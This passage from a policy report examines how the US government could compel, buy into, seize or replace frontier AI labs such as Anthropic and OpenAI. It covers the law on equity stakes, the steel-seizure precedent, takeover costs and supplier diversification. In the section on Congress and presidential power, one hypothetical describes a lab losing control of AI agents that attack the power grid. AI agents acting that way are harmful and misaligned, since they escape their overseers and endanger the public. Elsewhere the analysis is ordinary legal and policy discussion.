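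The same method wouldn't work for a frontier lab unless it had large grants to convert into shares. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* makes this point about Nvidia. The government could offer new grants, as it did in May when it promised about $2 billion to nine quantum computing companies in return for shares. But Congress would have to provide the money, and $2 billion would buy less than 0.25% of OpenAI.

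The Pentagon used the Defense Production Act for its $400 million investment in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. Officials might use the same law to help a lab build data centres in return for shares, but the law is poorly suited to a scheme to pay dividends to households.

A donation would avoid the cost of buying shares, but it also needs a legal basis. The Treasury and the Commerce Department may each accept and hold gifts that help with their own work, so Bessent or Lutnick could try to use that power to justify taking the shares. Either would still need Congress's approval to pay the proceeds to the public, because federal agencies can't create spending programmes with money they receive. DeHaven says that an executive order can't create a sovereign wealth fund. Ziady (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that people familiar with the talks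 told the Financial Times that a deal might need an act of Congress.

OpenAI's investors could also object if its directors gave away $42.6 billion of the company. The directors would have to explain what the business got in return, and the true answer might include goodwill in Washington. Saying so would strengthen the suspicion that OpenAI was buying favours.

### Objections to public shareholdings

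DeHaven's main objection is that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, so it can't be neutral if it also owns part of them. If OpenAI were valued at $1.4 trillion and a safety rule cut that by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose $7 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow.

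The government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, which gives it a larger interest in a profitable lab's earnings than a 5% stake would. But the tax also applies to the lab's competitors. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of a start-up that threatened its business, officials would have a reason to favour OpenAI. Equal stakes in every large lab would reduce favouritism among them but would not protect smaller companies.

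The political incentive may be stronger than the financial one. The Intel stake was worth more than $50 billion by May, and Trump complained that he wasn't getting credit for it, according to Malay Mail (2026). A president who boasts about a share price would find it awkward to approve a rule that lowered it. An independent manager with no voting rights would reduce this problem, though the president could still follow the share price.

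Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, predicted that nobody abroad would trust a lab partly owned by the American government. According to Buntz, he compared this to American distrust of the Chinese company Huawei and joked that the French lab Mistral would benefit. A passive stake wouldn't give officials access to customers' data, and American law already lets them demand data from companies based in the United States. Foreign governments might still see the stake as a reason to buy elsewhere. Intel warned investors that government ownership could hurt its international business.

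Another concern is that OpenAI would be giving the government shares in return for political protection. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* suggests that close ties to Washington before a stock market listing could shield the company from regulation. So far those ties haven't protected it much. In June, after more than a year of talks about shares, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. An actual stake might protect the company better than an offer, especially in a crisis, when the government would have its own investment to rescue.

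Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description fits if the government pays for new shares, but not if the shares are donated, because a donation puts no public money into the company. A donated stake could still lead to a bailout later, if Congress feels obliged to save a failing lab because millions of voters receive money from it. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a future Congress could find the money elsewhere.

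David Sacks opposes the idea for a different reason, warning that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to a Chinese-style system of social control. He also worried about what Democrats might do with the shares once in power. This is a serious problem for any president who wants more discretion over the labs, because his successor would inherit the stake.

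### The cut of Nvidia's China sales

The government can also take a share of a company's income without owning any of the company. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay 15% of its revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. That December, Trump announced a 25% share for a more powerful chip. A January 2026 licensing rule directs part of the proceeds to the government. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* estimates that part at 15 to 20%.

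The legal basis for such payments is doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Nvidia is unlikely to complain, because it couldn't make the sales without a licence.

The arrangement also gives the government a reason to allow sales that its security officials might prefer to stop, because blocking them, as Amodei wants, would now cost the Treasury money. Officials could ask a lab for a similar payment if they again required licences for foreign use of its models, as they did in June, though there is no public evidence that they have asked for one.

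### The position in December

The government had stakes in 41 companies by the start of December, according to a Cato count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. No stake in a frontier lab had been announced, but Trump was considering one in Nvidia. He told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake but didn't want to be sued, then told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". White House officials said he hadn't raised the idea with Nvidia.

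Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, so a government investment could also benefit him. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments independently. DeHaven expects Democrats to investigate the government's stakes once they take over Congress in January. They could also use spending bills to forbid new stakes, although Trump could veto those bills.

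## Taking over a lab outright

Even a large shareholding can leave a company's managers in charge. To run a lab itself, the government would have to take over the whole company, and a president almost certainly couldn't do that without an act of Congress. The main precedent is a Supreme Court case about steel mills.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951, during the Korean War, American steel companies and their workers failed to agree on new contracts. The union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. President Truman thought a stoppage would endanger national defence, because almost every weapon needed steel. A few hours before the strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States. They obeyed under protest and sued. Truman reported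 the seizure to Congress, which did nothing.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". (Congress later let that part of the Act lapse.) Black also rejected the argument that a commander in chief may take over factories to keep a labour dispute from stopping production, calling this "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

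The government held the mills for almost eight weeks. A district judge ordered it to stop on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. Eight weeks of government management makes little difference to a steel mill, but officials who took over an AI lab could copy the model weights on the first day. To prevent that, the lab's lawyers would need a restraining order within hours. A judge could later order the officials to delete the copies, but would have trouble checking that they had.

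### With, without and against Congress

The other five justices in the majority each wrote a separate opinion, and later courts have relied most on Robert Jackson's. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress had done, as Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarises.

A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. Justice Jackson wrote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* that a seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions" in its favour. Suppose Congress passed a law letting the president take over any company whose AI presented a grave danger to the country, and he used it against OpenAI. OpenAI's owners could still demand payment and fair procedure, but they probably wouldn't get the company back.

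If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where his authority depends largely on the circumstances. Several justices were unwilling to rule out emergency action. Harold Burton left open what a president might do in the face of an "imminent invasion or threatened attack", and Tom Clark thought the president had extensive authority in a grave national emergency, according to vLex's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. If a lab lost control of AI agents that were attacking the power grid, for example, a president could argue for switching off the lab's computers at once. He would have a much weaker argument for keeping the company after the attack had ended.

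The president is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. If the new Congress rejected a takeover bill in 2027 and Trump seized Anthropic anyway, he would almost certainly lose in court. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category, although no law expressly prohibited it, because Congress had written its own procedures for seizing plants and in 1947 had refused to let presidents use seizure to settle strikes. Some of those procedures are still law, so a judge might well treat the seizure of a lab the same way even if Congress had never voted on it. The tariff ruling of February 2026 also suggests that the current Supreme Court will not readily find broad economic powers in a vague statute.

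### The law on plants that refuse military orders

The nearest existing statute is 50 U.S.C. § 3816, passed in 1948. It is the other seizure law that Truman decided not to use, and unlike the Defense Production Act it has no expiry date. According to the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, a seizure would go like this:

1. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, or for the old Atomic Energy Commission.
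2. If the order is worth more than $25 million, he notifies the armed services committees and waits 60 days while Congress is in session. Either house may disapprove the order in that time.
3. He places the order with a company that can produce the goods, and the company must put it ahead of other work.
4. If the company refuses, delivers late or supplies the wrong quality, he may take "immediate possession" of its plant, mine or other facility and have an agency operate it.
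5. The government pays fair compensation, in the form of rent.

Executives who wilfully refuse to prioritise or fill the order can go to prison for up to three years. The safeguard of a one-house veto is probably no longer valid, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single house of Congress can't veto executive action. The notice and the 60-day wait may still apply.

If the Pentagon ordered a $200 million military version of Claude under this section and Anthropic refused, the government would have difficulty applying almost every important word of the law. "Articles or materials" suggests physical goods. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law did not include digital files sent over the internet. A judge might read the 1948 law differently, but Congress was certainly thinking of goods such as shells and engines.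 The Pentagon could perhaps ask for the weights on a physical drive.

The word "exclusively" is another obstacle. Intelligence agencies also used Claude Gov, so the Pentagon would need a version that Congress had authorised for the armed forces alone. The power of possession also covers only a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused an order. Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity from cloud providers, which would not have refused one. Google, Meta and xAI own large data centres, so they would be easier targets in this respect.

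Even if the government won on all these points, it would get less than a takeover. The section is a way to enforce an order. Officials could occupy the facility and produce what the armed forces needed, but Anthropic's shareholders would keep the company. Nothing in the section lets officials take the shares or run Claude as a business for hospitals and banks.

A second law, 10 U.S.C. § 4882, might fit a lab better, but it applies only during a war or when war is imminent. It covers plants that can make "necessary supplies for the armed forces", even if the supplies are not exclusively for military use, and sets no waiting period for large orders, according to the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*. The company must again refuse an order first, and the government again pays rent. A court would have to decide whether a conflict counted as a war without a declaration by Congress, and whether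 a data centre is a manufacturing plant.

An older wartime provision allows the president to take over a factory even when there is no contract. If the owner rejects his offer of compensation, the government pays half that amount immediately and the owner can sue for the rest, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §82*. The provision's definition of "war material" covers such things as arms, ammunition and equipment for ships and aircraft, so AI would not fit easily. President George H. W. Bush cited both this provision and § 3816 in a January 1991 order, days before the air war against Iraq, according to notes in the U.S. Code. He wanted supplies delivered quickly.

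### What a new law would have to contain

A president who wanted to own a lab would therefore need Congress to pass something new. At a minimum, the law would have to settle the following:

1. **Which companies it covers.** Congress may not punish a named company by statute, since the Constitution forbids bills of attainder. A general test, such as computing power used in training, would be safer than a list of names. Naming a company isn't always fatal, though. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that named TikTok, partly because it did not regard a forced sale as punishment.
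2. **What the government gets.** If it takes the shares, it also gets the company's contracts and debts. If it takes selected assets, it can leave the debts behind, but it has to list everything it needs.
3. **Who runs the company.** The law would have to override arrangements such as the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors, and say whether the president could dismiss the new managers at will.
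4. **How owners are paid.** Congress would have to provide the money or authorise borrowing, and choose a court to hear disputes about the price.
5. **How the takeover ends.** Without a date or a condition for returning the company, a temporary emergency measure could easily become permanent.

The third item could cause the most conflict between a president and Congress. A president who wanted discretion would prefer managers he could fire. A Democratic majority would be unlikely to give Trump that power, and he could veto a bill that put the lab under an independent board.

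### What the owners would be owed

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts generally ask what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time. They try to ignore price changes caused by the expected seizure, so officials couldn't drive down share prices with talk of nationalisation and then pay the lower price.

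The government may pay after it takes possession, provided the owner has a reliable way to sue for the money. Compensation is less certain if the seizure is unlawful. In *Youngstown*, the government argued that the steel companies didn't need an injunction because they could claim compensation later. The Court replied that its earlier decisions cast doubt on their right to be paid for property that officials had taken unlawfully. It also thought the damage from government management would be hard to measure.

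The government would also have to pay for taking temporary control. During the Second World War, the army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes. The company lost its customers because it had no other plant to serve them from. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the effect on the customer business as well as rent for the building and machines. A lab could make a similar claim if officials used its computers for a year and its customers moved to a competitor. That loss might be far larger than the rent.

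Trade secrets matter most because much of a lab's value lies in its weights and training methods. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data on its pesticides, and a new law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when assessing competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets can be property. The right to keep others out is central to such property, and disclosure destroys that right.

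Monsanto won only in part. The law guaranteed confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on it, and the government would owe compensation if it used or disclosed data submitted in those years in breach of that guarantee. The government owed nothing for data submitted later, when Monsanto knew what the agency might do with it. Monsanto also could not get an injunction to stop the disclosure, because it could sue for compensation afterwards.

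If officials seized Claude's weights and gave them to a rival, Anthropic would have a strong claim to compensation for most of their value. The claim would be weaker if Anthropic had submitted the model for testing under rules that allowed the government to keep and share a copy. The labs therefore have a financial reason to insist on written confidentiality terms before they submit models to CAISI. If the government kept a copy only for its own use, the loss would be harder to value because Anthropic could still sell Claude, and a court might award something like a licence fee.

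### The price of one lab

Anthropic is the easiest lab to value because its shares trade publicly. They closed at $121.04 on 3 December 2026, which made the company worth $1.62 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). That figure counts only issued shares. On the first day of trading, including employees' options and restricted shares raised the value from $1.27 trillion to $1.75 trillion (the fully diluted figure), according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The same ratio gives a fully diluted value of roughly $2.2 trillion in December, which agrees with the headline of ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

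For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects $1.88 trillion in 2026 for discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year, which pays for the armed forces and most agencies. OpenAI's last confirmed valuation was $852 billion in March. By December it was trying to raise money at $1.25 trillion, less than it had wanted in September, and had not closed the deal, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

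| Price of the whole company | Amount | Share of a year's discretionary spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on 3 December, issued shares | $1.62 trillion | 86% |
| Anthropic on 3 December, fully diluted | About $2.2 trillion | About 116% |
| OpenAI, valuation confirmed in March | $852 billion | 45% |
| OpenAI, valuation sought in December | $1.25 trillion | 66% |

Anthropic alone would cost almost twice the 2026 defence budget of $885 billion. The actual cost would probably fall between the two Anthropic figures, because an option is worth less than a share and some employees have not yet earned theirs. It would also depend heavily on the date. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. At that price the issued shares were worth just under $1 trillion, over $600 billion below their value eight days later.

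The government would get a valuable company, including whatever remained of the roughly $105 billion that Anthropic had just raised, so the purchase would not be a loss in the way that ordinary spending is. But Congress would still have to provide the money. Borrowing $1.62 trillion at 4.1%, the rate CBO projects for ten-year government debt, would cost about $66 billion a year in interest. Anthropic couldn't cover that from profits yet, since it had an operating loss of $567 million in its latest reported quarter.

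### Four earlier takeovers

The American government has taken control of private businesses many times, usually during a war or a financial crisis. The four cases below differ in how much control the government took and for how long.

| Case | Authority | Duration | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | A 1916 law on wartime transport, then the Federal Control Act of 1918 | December 1917 to March 1920 | Rent equal to the railways' average operating income over three earlier years | The government coordinated traffic, lost over $1 billion and returned the railways |
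| Wartime plants, 1941–45 | Laws of 1940 and 1943, and sometimes the president's claimed inherent power | Days to years | Owners kept title and could claim for losses | Production usually resumed, often under the same managers |
| AIG | The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power | September 2008 to December 2012 | No separate payment to shareholders, while AIG received a loan of up to $85 billion | The government got 79.9% of the company, replaced its chief executive and later reported a $22.7 billion profit |
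| Atomic energy | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Private reactors from 1954, private nuclear fuel from 1964, weapons still under state control | Payment for private property taken, though public money had built most of the plants | A state monopoly, with private companies running many sites under contract |

The railways are the best example of a large takeover that Congress supported. President Wilson had statutory authority before he acted, and Congress then set the rent the government would pay. Railway workers did much the same jobs under government control as before, and the government didn't have to develop better locomotives every few months to keep the railways useful.

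In most plant seizures during the Second World War, the US government wanted to end a strike or make a company obey a labour ruling, so an officer took formal charge while the usual managers kept working. Seizures were harder when the owner resisted. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office, but the army then had trouble getting the company's staff to cooperate.

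AIG, a huge insurer, gave up control because it was about to go bankrupt. A former AIG chief executive's company sued over the terms, and in 2015 a judge found that the government had no legal right to demand shares in AIG. The judge awarded no damages, since AIG's shareholders would have lost everything without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the claim because it belonged to AIG itself.

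OpenAI is the lab most likely to need help. It had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, including stock compensation, and investors were reluctant to meet its terms. But its position was still far stronger than AIG's, because it had raised $122 billion earlier in the year. If OpenAI did run out of money, officials couldn't repeat the AIG deal, because a 2010 law stopped the Federal Reserve from using emergency loans to rescue a single company. Congress would have to provide the money, and could ask for control in return.

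Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a permanent state monopoly. But the government had paid for the Manhattan Project from the start and already owned the bombs and most of the factories, so in 1946 Congress mainly had to decide which part of the government would control them. To create a similar monopoly over frontier AI, the government would have to buy or close several of the most valuable companies in the world.

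### What a working takeover would need

Suppose Congress passes and funds a law to take over Anthropic. To keep Claude running and improving, officials would need several things, and a statute can transfer some of them much more fully than others.

| Needed | What the law can transfer | What it can't secure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Ownership and possession | Continued improvement |
| Rented compute | The contracts, or the provider's property if Congress pays for that too | The cloud companies' willing cooperation |
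| Staff | Employment contracts, in some cases | Anyone's decision to stay |
| Foreign operations | The parent company's shares in its subsidiaries | Acceptance by foreign courts and governments |
| Customers | Existing contracts | Renewals and trust |

The weights would be the easiest part of a lab for the government to take. They are files on servers in known places, and a judge could punish anyone who deleted them. But a model that the government took and didn't improve would soon fall behind newer ones.

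Officials would need compute to improve the model. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to data centres and other computing infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*. An earlier estimate was $518 billion over about ten years, of which some 80% could not be cancelled, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece. If the government took over the company, it would inherit those bills on top of the purchase price. If it took only the weights, it would avoid the bills but could train the next model only on computers it already owned. Suppliers' contracts might also let them leave after a change of ownership, in which case the new law would have to override those terms.

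The greatest weakness of a takeover is that the staff could leave. Anthropic has about 5,000 employees, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for crime, and American courts don't order people to keep working for an employer. California also refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. A researcher who disliked the new owner could join Google the following week or start a company with colleagues.

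Compensation could make this worse. Many employees have much of their wealth in Anthropic shares, and some have to stay to earn the rest of their shares. If the government paid cash for all the shares at once, including the unearned ones, these employees would become rich and lose one of their main reasons to stay. It could instead turn unearned shares into bonuses paid over several years. Ordinary federal salaries would be far too low, so the lab would need its own pay rules.

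OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power employees can have. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Staff might be less united against a government, particularly in a war, and some would probably stay because they felt it was patriotic. But some of Anthropic's staff joined because of the limits it sets on its models. Officials who wanted to remove those limits would need the help of these employees, who would be the least likely to give it.

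Management might not cooperate either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that after the stock market listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". He was talking about the pace of development. A lawful takeover would remove his authority to keep that promise, but many of the people who know how to train Claude might leave with him.

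Foreign operations also raise a legal problem. If the government took over a lab's American parent company, it would own the foreign subsidiaries on paper. But foreign courts don't always recognise one state's seizure of property inside another, and a foreign regulator could restrict what Washington did with local data. The difficulty would be greatest with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. Britain could use its national security law to intervene.

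Google's and Meta's AI divisions and xAI are also parts of larger businesses. If the government bought Google's shares to take over its AI work, it would also acquire a search engine and an advertising business. It would get SpaceX's rockets along with xAI. Taking only the AI division would require the same kind of split as the one in the Sanders bill.

Customers could leave a nationalized lab when their contracts allowed it. A bank might worry about giving its documents to a government-owned model, and foreign companies would have more reason to worry. Customers' payments help cover the cost of compute, so Congress would have to provide more money for each customer who left.

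If the government took over only one lab, the others would stay private and could hire its researchers and serve its customers. The government could prevent this by taking over all the leading labs, at several times the price, or by legally restricting the other labs' hiring and training. A short occupation to stop a dangerous system would avoid most of these problems, because the government would need loyal researchers and paying customers only if it operated the lab for years.

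### What people have said about the likelihood

Most public talk of nationalisation has come from executives and commentators. In March 2026, shortly after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, Altman wrote that he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A government project could begin with new laboratories and willing staff, so Altman's remark doesn't amount to support for seizing OpenAI.

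Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, was more threatening. He told a conference that month that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, the result would be nationalisation. Musk replied, "Good point". Palantir sells software to the armed forces, and Karp was urging other executives to cooperate with them, so his prediction is partly a sales argument, though he also has unusually good contacts in the Pentagon. Kevin Roose, co-host of the technology podcast Hard Fork, worried that the Anthropic dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation.

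By the autumn, some people were calling for a takeover on its merits. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argued that oligarchs should not control a technology he compared to a weapon of mass destruction. Ackerman is a journalist and has no role in making government policy.

No official had announced a plan to take over a frontier lab by early December. In February, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic's service under the Defense Production Act, which would have left the company with its owners. When Trump said "I might" in September, he was referring only to minority stakes, and he has said he won't nationalise the labs. The government could prepare a plan in secret, but it couldn't carry out a lasting takeover that way, because it would have to ask Congress for a new law and, for a company like Anthropic, more than a trillion dollars.

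## Depending on private models less: several suppliers, open models and contract terms

A government that can easily replace a lab has much less reason to compel it, buy into it or seize it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The government can reduce its dependence by using several suppliers, running open-weight models on its own machines, or writing better contracts.

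### How hard Claude was to remove

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to drop Claude on 27 February, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Military staff were using Claude inside Maven, Palantir's command platform. People cited by Manson and Eastland in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* said Claude was working well and had become central to the operations against Iran. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

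The Pentagon twice pushed back its deadline for removing Claude. The six months Hegseth originally allowed would have ended on 27 August. A 180-day memo in March moved the deadline to early September, with exemptions only where no viable alternative existed, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, making the deadline 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

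Accounts conflict on how completely the military had stopped using Claude. In August, officials said that close to 100% of the classified systems had switched and that Maven no longer used Claude. In September, Michael put the figure at about 90%. People familiar with the work told the BBC that the military was still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran in the week before the October announcement, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement had not affected operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar and Michael are well placed to know, but both have reasons to describe the change as smooth.

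The Pentagon managed to replace Claude during a war, so it could operate without it. It is less clear whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but these are users' opinions rather than test results.

Contractors also had to find out where they used Claude. A company might buy a document-search tool without knowing that it sends requests to Claude. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every Anthropic product in their systems by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. Within about a month, the Air Force told contractors to "stand by" and said they didn't have to remove anything for now, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. The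 Air Force warned that its guidance could change again with the litigation, so the reversal may be due to the lawsuits as well as any technical trouble. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it doesn't rely on a single language model for any part of its work.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept an exception that let it use Anthropic's Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former official told the New York Times that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". Breaking Defense reported that Michael and Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, replied that Mythos was only the first of a new generation of such models. If they are right, the NSA won't depend on Anthropic for long. But if it always needs the best hacking model, it will depend on whichever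 lab has it, however many other suppliers it signs up.

### Several suppliers

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI tools from seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI. The tools are for "lawful operational use", according to Valinsky (2026) in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*. Oracle joined a few hours later. Only three of the eight suppliers are established makers of closed frontier models that could replace Claude: OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, through xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supply cloud computing, Nvidia mainly supplies chips, and Reflection is a start-up.

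The Pentagon built GenAI.mil for unclassified work by more than 3 million staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). But an official said that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Updating an approved supplier's model is evidently much faster than adding a new supplier, so a backup supplier is most useful if the Pentagon adds it before it is needed.

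Switching an agency's software from one model to another usually takes four steps:

1. **Security approval.** Officials decide how sensitive the data may be that the model and its cloud handle. ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil have approval at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Secret data needs Level 6.
2. **Integration.** Engineers connect the model to the agency's data and programs. They may have to rewrite instructions that worked well with Claude but confuse ChatGPT.
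3. **Testing.** The agency gives the new model the old one's tasks and looks for errors, which may turn up in different places.
4. **Retraining of staff.** Users learn what the new model does well and when to distrust it.

Even after all this, a model may be less useful than its commercial version. One official told Vincent that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. GenAI.mil had no API to let other software use its models, so the official couldn't build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox. These times are one official's estimate, but a better model would not remove the platform's limits.

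Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, is trying to make switching routine. It is building systems that let its operators swap models regardless of who made them, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). This creates extra work for engineers, who must keep testing models that few people currently use. They may also have to avoid a model's best features if the alternatives lack them.

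### Open-weight models on government machines

A supplier can't withdraw an open-weight model from an agency that has already downloaded it. The agency can also keep one version indefinitely, run it on an isolated network and retrain it to stop refusing certain tasks. Two of the companies in the May agreements offer an American source of such models. Nvidia publishes a family called Nemotron, and Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, aims to build open models at the frontier.

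Open-weight models can still come with legal limits. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies. Before then, Meta couldn't have stopped an agency from running a downloaded copy for military purposes, but the agency would have been breaking the licence.

The main disadvantage of open models is that they lag behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the gap at about four months, close to Mozilla's estimate. These figures include strong Chinese models, so an agency that used only American open models might be further behind. A few months may hardly matter for summarising reports, but when defenders are looking for software flaws, an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that theirs missed.

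Chinese models are an awkward option. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command's systems should be able to run even a Chinese open-source model if operators wanted one, with "no politics". An isolated network would stop the model from sending data to China, but not from behaving badly in situations nobody had tested. The Pentagon made a similar argument about hidden flaws in Claude, and it would be more plausible for a model made under a rival government's influence.

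With open models, the agency also has to run the system and fix problems without the developer's help. If Nvidia or Reflection stopped publishing new weights, the agency would have to adopt another open model or train its own to keep up.

### Better contract terms

The "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth ordered in January removes a supplier's contractual right to object to a lawful operation. Toh and Mullins say the Pentagon's newer deals appear to give it more control over how it uses the models. But the clause would not remove refusals trained into the models, and the Pentagon and its suppliers can still disagree about what is lawful.

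Holding a copy of a model's weights would protect the government if the supplier wanted to leave. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes. It has much less power over a copy in a classified cloud, as with Claude Gov, but the government's right to use that copy may end with the contract. A stronger contract would let the government keep using the copy for a fixed period, or a third party could hold the weights in escrow and release them if the supplier withdrew.

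Labs would probably resist this or charge a lot for it, because the weights are among their most valuable secrets. Under its usual purchasing rules, the Pentagon buys commercial software on the licence the seller offers the public, unless that licence breaks procurement law or doesn't meet the Pentagon's needs. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes tension between the Pentagon and AI developers over intellectual property in late 2025, before the quarrel with Anthropic became public.

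Agencies can also require notice before updates so that they can test a new version before relying on it. But testing delays adoption. If a lab releases a model every two months and approval takes two months, the agency will always be about one version behind.

A continuity clause obliges a supplier to keep providing service and technical help for some time after a contract ends. If the supplier breaks this promise, a court may award the agency money, but that doesn't help a commander who needs the model right away. In 2026, Anthropic had offered to help with a transition, and Hegseth himself set the deadline. The removal of Claude is therefore good evidence of how long switching takes, but little evidence of how likely suppliers are to withdraw.

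### The memorandum of 5 June

Trump included several of these ideas in an instruction to the national security agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The memorandum binds agencies and affects suppliers mainly through their contracts.

| What the memorandum requires | Who has to act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| No company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that a mission depends on without the government's approval | All national security agencies | None given |
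| Agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontracts | The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads | None given, but waivers last a year at most |
| Purchasing procedures quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies | 120 days, or 3 October |
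| A plan gives agencies enough computing power, including high-security AI data centres | The president's science adviser and the budget office | 90 days, or 3 September |
| Standard methods exist for testing national security AI | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence | 120 days, or 3 October |

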